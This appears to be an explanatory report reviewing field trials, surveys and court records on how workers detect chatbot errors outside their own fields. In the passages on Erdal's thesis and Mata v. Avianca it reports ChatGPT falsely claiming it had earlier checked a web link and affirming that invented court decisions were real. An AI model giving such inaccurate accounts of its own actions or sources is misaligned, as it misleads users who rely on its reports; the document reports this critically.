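People sometimes ask chatbots a single question outside their field, as when a lawyer asks about ibuprofen, but they also use them to do whole tasks from another occupation, as when a software developer writes a marketing article or a management consultant writes code. Researchers have tested this second use with employees of real companies on realistic tasks. However, they mostly graded the finished work, which gives only indirect evidence of whether people noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

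### Writing another department's articles

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of employees at IG, a British online trading company. All 78 participants planned an article for the company's website, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. Twelve were web analysts, who did this as part of their job. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who worked in the same department but did not usually write such articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing. The researchers randomly chose who could use a generative AI tool built for the company.

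IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. The averages below come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| | Plans without AI | Plans with AI | Articles with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

All three groups made better plans with AI than the web analysts made without it. At writing, the marketing specialists did almost as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists were about half a point behind.

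The technology specialists' articles were no better with AI than without it. Harvard Business Review reports their average scores as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, but *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as the score with AI. Across all groups, AI cut the average planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

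It is harder to say how much AI helped the marketing specialists write. Harvard Business Review reports that the web analysts wrote the best articles without AI, but it gives no scores for them or the marketing specialists in that condition, so the gap AI closed may have been large or small. The comparison with experts also rests on only 12 web analysts, some of whom worked without AI, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a remaining difference between the two groups.

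### Knowledge distance

Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the results by "knowledge distance", how far a task is from what a worker has learned in her own occupation. Rand compares this to how someone who plays one woodwind instrument can pick up another fairly easily but would struggle with a violin. The researchers use the term "GenAI wall" for the point where AI can no longer make up for this distance.

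How much a chatbot can help people working outside their occupation also depends on the task. A plan for an article follows a template, and even a novice can tell whether a suggested heading fits the topic. Writing the article requires many small judgements about tone and emphasis that people learn through experience.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only loosely. The experiment used occupation as its measure of knowledge distance, but the three occupations may also differ in how much their members write or care about marketing. Without AI, marketing specialists planned as badly as technology specialists, even though their own work was closer to the job. Participants also crossed occupations in only one direction. The web analysts did not try writing software, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also struggle outside their occupation.

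### Accepting poor text or spoiling good text

Published accounts of the experiment describe technology specialists both accepting poor text from the AI and spoiling good text, either of which could explain their weaker articles. According to Harvard Business Review, many copied and pasted the AI's suggestions because they couldn't judge how to adapt them. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, say instead that the specialists often made the text worse by cutting passages that sounded like marketing, removing calls to action and making articles too short to do well in search results. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

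Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that people who don't understand an area "are just performing at the baseline of the model" and may catch only blatant errors. His description fits the people who pasted the text unchanged, but those who cut useful passages would have done worse than the model on its own.

All three groups used the same tool, so the half-point gap must come from what people did with it. If the technology specialists mostly pasted its text, the marketing specialists must have improved on that text or asked for something better, whereas if the marketing specialists mostly pasted it, the technology specialists must have made it worse. Graders could settle this by scoring the AI's unedited drafts, but none of these accounts reports such a score.

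The accounts of spoiled text suggest that people can bring their own field's standards, as well as their trust, to work outside it. Technology specialists judged the articles as if they were technical documentation, which should be short and direct. A lawyer might similarly skip a warning in a chatbot's reply about ibuprofen because it reads like contract boilerplate. She would then be relying on the chatbot too little outside her own field, the opposite of what the Gell-Mann story predicts.

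A quality score can't distinguish these mistakes. Suppose an AI draft makes 100 claims, ten of them wrong. One employee pastes it unchanged. Another corrects eight of the errors but replaces eight right claims with mistakes of her own. Both end up with 90 right claims, so a grader who counted errors would give them the same score, even though the first employee showed no discrimination between right and wrong claims and the second had a d′ of about 2.2.

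### Consultants doing data science

A larger trial found bigger gains outside people's own occupation. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, tasks that data scientists normally do. Half the consultants received ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session on using it for technical problems. The others received training on Google and on websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three:

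- Coding: write Python code to clean and combine two sets of sales data and find the five customers with the highest averages.
- Statistics: find mistakes in an AI-written analysis, interpret graphs and calculate probabilities.
- Prediction: use past football results to work out how predictable each match was.

The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. They compared the 487 consultants who completed both tasks with 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

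| Points below the data scientists | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

On the coding task, consultants with ChatGPT scored 14 points lower than data scientists without it. Wiles and colleagues say the two groups did equally well because the difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the consultants could have been about 30 points worse. The data scientists might also have scored higher with ChatGPT.

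The coding score also gives credit for each correct step. The researchers had planned to score the final answer, but switched to counting steps because almost nobody got it right in the time allowed. Only five of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT identified all five customers correctly, and none of those without it did. A data scientist could finish a job that was mostly done, but a manager who only wanted the five names would usually have received a wrong list.

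Consultants who had never coded gained about 55 points from ChatGPT on the coding task, slightly more than those who were comfortable with coding. This seems to contradict the idea that AI helps people less as tasks get further from what they know. BCG's own article on the trial suggests that consultants knew what a correct result should look like because they often clean data with software that requires no code. In that respect, the task was closer to their own work than it seemed.

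The results of the prediction task looked more like the wall at IG. ChatGPT raised the scores of people comfortable with coding by 27 points and those of people who had never coded by only 9, though this difference could be due to chance. BCG says that ChatGPT tended to misunderstand the goal when someone pasted in the whole task, and that consultants who used it were more likely to be led astray than those who didn't. The consultants who used it still scored higher on average, so the gains among those it helped must have outweighed the losses among those it misled.

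### Finding errors in ChatGPT's statistics

One part of the statistics task comes close to measuring error detection. Consultants had to find the reasoning errors in an analysis plan, of the kind ChatGPT might produce, for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. They scored 42 points below the benchmark without ChatGPT and about 3 points below it with ChatGPT.

Consultants who knew little statistics found many more errors in an AI's work with a chatbot's help. The lawyer could do something similar by pasting the reply about ibuprofen into a new chat and asking what is wrong with it. But the consultants knew they were supposed to find mistakes, whereas the lawyer has no particular reason to suspect one. Wiles and colleagues also don't report how often consultants objected to sound reasoning, and a chatbot asked to find faults may claim to find them even in a correct answer.

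### More trust, but no more knowledge

After the tasks, everyone answered questions on coding, statistics and machine learning without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it for the tasks did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while she has it on. The trial was short and participants did not know there would be a test, so people might learn more with practice or a reason to remember. But if using a chatbot outside one's field teaches so little, users may not get much better at spotting its errors there.

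A professional's trust in the chatbot may grow anyway. Before and after the tasks, participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer a set of questions correctly. The seven questions they saw afterwards had little to do with the data-science tasks, and included a crossword clue, the best move in a game of noughts and crosses, and how to split a restaurant bill. GPT-4 could answer only three of the seven. The two groups were about equally confident before the tasks, but their estimates differed afterwards. This comparison uses averages calculated from the paper's results for each question.

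| Average estimate that GPT-4 would be right | Had not used ChatGPT | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions it could answer | 74% | 77% |
| Four questions it could not answer | 70% | 77% |

People who had not used ChatGPT in the trial gave slightly higher estimates for the questions it could answer than for those it could not. Those who had used it gave the same estimate for both kinds, so their confidence had risen most on the questions ChatGPT could not answer.

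The experiment is unusually direct evidence that trust in ChatGPT carries over to unrelated tasks, because the researchers randomly decided who would use it and then asked about such tasks. Trust may have carried over partly because consultants with little knowledge of data science probably missed many of ChatGPT's mistakes. However, the training session may have raised their opinion of ChatGPT before they started the tasks. A comparison group that received the training but did not do the tasks would have separated the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show whether consultants would have become equally confident after using ChatGPT in their own field, where they could have caught more errors.

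Consultants who overestimated GPT-4 before the trial gained somewhat less from it, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level on any task. Those who were better at predicting what it could do gained about 32 points on the prediction task, compared with 13 for the rest. There was no such difference on the other two tasks, so this may be a chance result. But knowing a chatbot's limits could plausibly matter most on the task where it was most likely to mislead.

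Six of the paper's eight authors were current or former BCG employees, and another worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The lead author, Emma Wiles, was a paid consultant for BCG during the experiment. BCG and OpenAI designed the tasks together. The researchers registered their plans in advance and reported unwelcome results, such as the lack of learning. BCG's article on the experiment calls the answer to whether AI can expand what workers can do "an unequivocal yes", while the paper warns that consultants using AI are not interchangeable with data scientists.

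### A mistake within the consultants' own field

An earlier trial at BCG found that a chatbot could make consultants worse at their own job. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, was first released as a working paper in 2023.

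About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could help with, all related to developing and marketing a new shoe. Compared with those who worked without GPT-4, those who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher.

The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply gave it all the material.

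| | Right recommendation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often on average than those without AI, 84.5% of whom were right. The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. The introduction to prompting seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the evidence for a difference between the two GPT-4 groups is weak.

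These consultants were experienced in this kind of work, and BCG uses similar cases to choose whom to hire. They also had reason to try hard because their performance could affect their bonuses. Their expertise therefore didn't protect all of them from the chatbot's mistake. It may still have protected many of them, since about 65% of those with GPT-4 got the right answer. No outsiders worked on the same case, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done.

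*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, says the consultants failed because they relied too much on the AI. Because the researchers assigned GPT-4 at random, access to it must have caused most or all of the 19-point drop. But they did not record what each consultant believed before seeing GPT-4's analysis. Some consultants may have worked out the right answer and then abandoned it, while others may never have read the interview notes closely. The shorter times are consistent with less careful reading.

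The AI also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know the right recommendation rated each consultant's argument from 1 to 10 for coherence and persuasiveness. Among consultants who gave the wrong recommendation, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. That would place their arguments above the average right answer written without AI, which scored 5.95. A manager outside the consultants' field who judged reports by their arguments would therefore have favoured some wrong ones.

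In the two BCG trials, chatbots harmed consultants' performance on a task in their own field and improved it on a task outside it, but the difference has more to do with how well the consultants could do each task alone. Most could solve the brand case without help, so bad advice could turn many right answers into wrong ones. Few could write Python, so even a flawed chatbot improved their work. A chatbot's wrong answer is therefore more likely to replace a right one when people work in their own field.

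### When imperfect checking is good enough

It can therefore pay to use a chatbot outside one's own field even if one misses most of its errors. Let p be the share of its answers that are right and h the share of wrong answers that the user notices and discards. If a right answer brings a benefit B, a wrong answer that she acts on does harm H, and the alternative is to have no answer at all, then using the chatbot is worthwhile on average when

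p × B > (1 − p) × (1 − h) × H

The figures below are invented and assume that she never discards a right answer.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Errors she notices | Worth using if a missed error does less harm than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 4.7 times the benefit of a right answer |
| 80% | 80% | 20 times the benefit |
| 95% | 15% | 22 times the benefit |

If a developer at IG plans an article badly, he wastes a little of an editor's time, so AI help is probably worthwhile even if he misses most of the AI's errors. The lawyer's question is riskier, because a wrong answer about a blood thinner could do far more harm than a tablet for a sore back does good.

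Without ChatGPT, BCG's novice coders often got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few fields, so anyone could see that the job was unfinished. With it, they could hand in a complete but wrong list of customers. A company that gives such work to non-specialists therefore needs someone who can check the result. At IG, the tool saved an average of about 105 minutes per article, which would leave plenty of time for checking. Olga Pirog, formerly IG's head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that after the study the tool's first drafts left expert writers free to refine articles before publication.

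All three trials used models that are now old. Both BCG trials used versions of GPT-4, and the IG researchers designed their experiment in 2024. A current model might solve the brand case on its own, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall at IG to move as AI improves. If the AI wrote better drafts, a developer who pasted one in would produce a better article without knowing any more about marketing, but a developer who cut everything that sounded like marketing would remove more good text.

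## Surveys, interviews and records of everyday use

In the field experiments, researchers chose the tasks and graded the work. In ordinary use, people decide what to ask a chatbot and whether to check the reply, and often nobody grades the result. Surveys, interviews and chat logs give some idea of what people do in ordinary use, though surveys and interviews rely on what people say they do.

### Confidence and reported critical thinking

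Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). They asked each participant to describe three real tasks, and kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. Nearly all the participants used ChatGPT.

For each task, participants rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5: in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. They said they had thought critically about 59% of the tasks. The table shows the survey's estimates converted into odds, with the other factors held constant.

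| Difference | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI one point higher | × 0.50 |
| Confidence in doing the task alone one point higher | × 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the output one point higher | × 1.36 |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work one standard deviation higher | × 1.68 |
| General trust in AI one standard deviation higher | × 0.99 (no clear association) |

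Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself were therefore associated with critical thinking in opposite directions, as the factory research on trust and self-confidence would suggest. The evidence is much stronger for confidence in the AI than for either kind of self-confidence.

Suppose the lawyer reports critical thinking on 70% of her legal tasks. If both of her self-confidence ratings are 4 for law but 2 for medicine, the estimates imply she will report it on about 43% of her medical tasks. If she also rates the chatbot one point higher on medicine, perhaps because she notices fewer of its errors, the figure falls to about 27%.

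This calculation assumes that differences between people also apply to one person moving between subjects. Each participant described several tasks, which allows comparisons within one person, but the published analysis combines these with comparisons between people. The survey also did not record whether each task was in the participant's own field.

In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) interpret the survey as showing that the effect of confidence depends on what the person is confident in. They also note that general trust in AI did not predict critical thinking. General trust could still matter, because someone who trusts AI in general may rate it higher on each task, and the analysis holds those ratings constant. If using AI in law raised the lawyer's general trust, and that trust raised her confidence in its drug answers, the analysis would attribute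 any resulting effect on critical thinking to her confidence in those answers.

### What the survey cannot show

Participants in this survey counted setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and changing the tone of a text as critical thinking, along with looking for errors. A worker who made an email sound less like a machine could therefore report thinking critically without having checked any facts.

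Lee and colleagues also had no record of whether the AI's output was right, so nobody can calculate over-reliance or d′ from their data. Two workers might report checking equally carefully even if one found every error and the other found none.

The associations have several possible causes. Self-confidence may lead people to check more, but people who think well of their own abilities may also describe their work more favorably. People may also care more about the tasks they know well. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation and that self-confidence may not match real expertise. They also found that participants sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a research workshop summary, describes the causes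 of critical thinking with AI as something researchers still need to test.

A lawyer in the survey paper used ChatGPT to find laws for a case, noticed that it made things up to agree with him, and spent valuable time verifying its answers. When he used the image generator DALL-E for visual reference, he saw no need to correct the results because the images served only an indirect purpose. He was more careful in his own field than outside it, but his reason for not correcting the images would not apply to a lawyer asking about a blood thinner.

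### Users who say they can spot errors

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 ChatGPT users between February and September 2024, mainly about gender bias but also about wrong answers. Most participants said they could generally tell whether an answer was accurate, especially if they knew the subject. One noticed mistakes on topics they were already researching. Another sometimes looked for odd phrasing, which is little help when a wrong answer is fluently written.

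The interviewers did not test these claims. They asked people to remember wrong answers, and people can remember only the errors they noticed. The lawyer misses most of a chatbot's errors about medicine, but she could still truthfully say that she had recognised every error she knew of.

Many participants nevertheless said they would be careful when a mistake could do harm. Seventeen of the 25 were reluctant to recommend ChatGPT to a doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis. For a quiz show with money at stake, 13 preferred search engines, books or online communities, and six chose ChatGPT. People can evidently be wary of a chatbot's medical answers without knowing any medicine. But these choices were hypothetical, and the interview encouraged participants to think about a chatbot's faults. Their trust in chatbots fell between the start and the end of the interview.

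### Students' trust by task

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* surveyed 115 students, 77 of them in computer science, which allows a rough comparison between people inside and outside a field. The computer science students trusted ChatGPT for coding about as much as the other students did, but trusted it more than the others did for editing and writing.

This looks a little like the Gell-Mann story, since the computer scientists trusted ChatGPT's prose more than its code. However, the survey compared them with other students, some of whom were closer to being experts on prose. A modern-languages student told the researchers that ChatGPT's writing sounded great if she skimmed it but didn't really say anything. The gap between the groups could come from expertise like hers as easily as from the computer scientists' lack of expertise in prose.

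It could also be due to chance. The researchers compared the two groups on 11 tasks, and neither difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for many comparisons. The paper does not report whether computer-science students trusted ChatGPT more for writing than for coding, which is the comparison relevant to the lawyer's case.

The paper reports that students as a whole trust chatbots differently for coding and for explaining. This finding is also doubtful, because the averages for the two tasks are almost identical (3.01 and 3.02 out of 5).

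Being able to test an answer also seems to matter. A computer-science student said he trusted ChatGPT with debugging because either its fix worked or he still had the bug. He could find out which within seconds by running his program.

### Testing a chatbot on something one already knows

Some users test a chatbot by asking it questions they can already answer, as a teacher does with a pupil. Erdal (2025) calls these "known answer requests" in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis in linguistics on how users respond to chatbot errors. The thesis analyses 24 conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

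These conversations show that some people run such tests, but not how many. Erdal selected conversations in which a user had recognised an error and pursued it over several turns. Users who tested a chatbot, got the right answer and moved on would not appear in this sample.

How well such a test predicts accuracy in another subject depends on the number of questions and on how closely accuracy in the two subjects is related. In an invented example, a chatbot is equally likely to be strong (95% right) or weak (70% right) in law, and has a 75% chance of being at the same level in medicine. The lawyer tests it on points of law she knows, and Bayes' rule gives these results.

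| Result of the test in law | Expected accuracy in law | Expected accuracy in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| One right answer | 84% | 83% |
| Ten right answers out of ten | 94% | 88% |
| One wrong answer | 74% | 78% |

She learns almost nothing from one right answer, because even the weak chatbot would usually have got it right. From ten right answers, she learns a good deal about the chatbot's reliability in law and about half as much about its reliability in medicine. If she asks about points that every textbook covers, she learns little about how it will handle a patient who takes several medicines.

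She would learn more about the chatbot's reliability on medicine by testing for a fault that could appear in any subject. She could ask it to explain the "rule of lateral tender", the legal term invented earlier to illustrate overclaiming. If it describes the rule in detail, she knows that it makes things up. She could also ask for references and look them up. One student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* did this and found that the references did not exist. He concluded that he couldn't trust ChatGPT in more complex situations, so a failure on one task lowered his trust in it for others.

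Asking the chatbot to explain a mistake is much less useful. In one conversation in Erdal's thesis, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a user the wrong web address for a laptop's support page. It then said the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked. A user who believed this would blame the website and see no reason to doubt the chatbot on anything else.

### Scientists who did not check the citations

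Even experts who check an answer closely can leave part of it unchecked. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to assess a question-answering system. Each chose three papers they had written and composed 12 questions about them, which kept the task at the centre of their own field. In two-hour sessions, they first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with a checklist of possible errors.

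| Type of error | Experts who found it unprompted | Experts who found it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

All ten compared the answers with their own papers and found many substantive errors without help, but only one set out to check the citations. Others noticed a false citation by accident, such as one expert who saw a mistake in their own name. The figure of eight is uncertain, because the paper's text names only five experts who found invented citations with the checklist. Whether the number was five or eight, experienced researchers used the checklist to find many errors that they could recognise but had not looked for.

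Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts may not have known that language models invent citations, and that checking citations takes time. The study has no detection rate because nobody counted all the errors in the answers. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, an older and much smaller model than those behind today's leading chatbots, so current systems may make different mistakes. The experts' habit of checking the science but not the references could still persist.

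### Being able to find an error and looking for one

An expert has to look for an error of this kind as well as be able to recognise it. As a simple approximation,

share of errors caught = share she looks for × share she recognises when she looks

The figures below are invented.

| What the lawyer checks | Looks for | Recognises when she looks | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal test in a reply about contracts | 90% | 80% | 72% |
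| Whether a cited case exists | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| A drug interaction, by rereading the reply | 90% | 15% | 14% |
| A drug interaction, by calling a pharmacist | 90% | 95% | 86% |

She catches fewer invented cases in her own field than errors about drugs, although she could recognise every invented case by searching a legal database. A person with no legal training could often do the same search. Expertise adds little to this kind of check, and a habit of looking up sources could carry over to any subject. Checking that a source exists has limits, because a real source may not support the claim the chatbot cites it for.

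The chance of recognising an error also affects whether a check is worth the trouble. The earlier rule for checking assumed that a check always finds the mistake. If it finds the mistake with probability h, the check is worth making when

cost of checking < (1 − expected accuracy) × h × harm from a wrong answer

If the chatbot is 80% accurate, rereading a legal reply is worth up to 16% of the harm a mistake would do. Rereading a reply about drugs is worth only 3%, but calling the pharmacist is worth 19%. The lawyer can therefore sensibly spend less time checking medical answers herself, provided she asks someone else when the stakes are high.

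*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research describing people as "cognitive misers", who prefer quick judgements to close scrutiny. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes an experiment on reasoning problems in which people accepted answers with less confidence when the problems took longer to solve. If people treat chatbot answers the same way, they may not check long, complicated replies as much as they should.

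In the survey by Lee and colleagues, participants explained in their own words why they did or did not think critically:

- Stakes: 116 of the 319 wanted to avoid bad outcomes, including a pharmacist who double-checked a professional document because an error might lead to suspension. Another 55 described tasks they considered trivial.
- Time: 44 mentioned a lack of it. A sales representative with a daily quota said that saving time was the reason for using AI at all.
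- Trust: 83 relied on the AI to do the task, often because it had done well on similar tasks.
- Ability: 58 had trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they did not know enough about the subject.

More expertise would most directly help the people in the last group. A pharmacist with a queue of customers may not check, despite knowing exactly what to look for.

### Invented cases in court

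Lawyers have strong reasons to check what they file, yet some have submitted invented court decisions. Erdal cites a public database that, by December 2025, contained several hundred legal cases in which parties filed material that AI had made up. Parties may represent themselves, so this is not a count of lawyers.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and the brief cited decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed text that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023, the judge fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

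The lawyer who had done the research said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. People are unlikely to check for a kind of error they don't know about, even when the stakes are high. He had even asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had said yes. He was also working near the edge of his field, because he usually practised in state courts and this claim involved federal law and an international treaty on air travel. A database that listed him only as a lawyer would not show this.

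Records like these prove that a legal education does not guarantee that a lawyer will check citations, but they can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because they contain only the failures that someone caught. A database of 500 cases would imply 1,000 filings with invented citations if courts caught half of them, and 10,000 if courts caught 5%. Nobody knows how many lawyers used a chatbot, found the invented citations and removed them before filing. A rising count could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use chatbots, or that judges and opponents have become more suspicious.

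The records also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show that a case does not exist by searching for it, but a chatbot's misleading summary of a real case may pass as an ordinary legal argument. Court records also capture a lawyer's failures in her own field because an opponent and a judge read what she files. If she gives her father bad advice about ibuprofen, it does not enter any court record. Comparing recorded failures inside and outside people's fields would therefore make experts look worse in their own fields than they are.

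Researchers could estimate the true rate by drawing a random sample of filings and checking every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. They would also need the chatbot's original drafts to learn how many errors lawyers catch.
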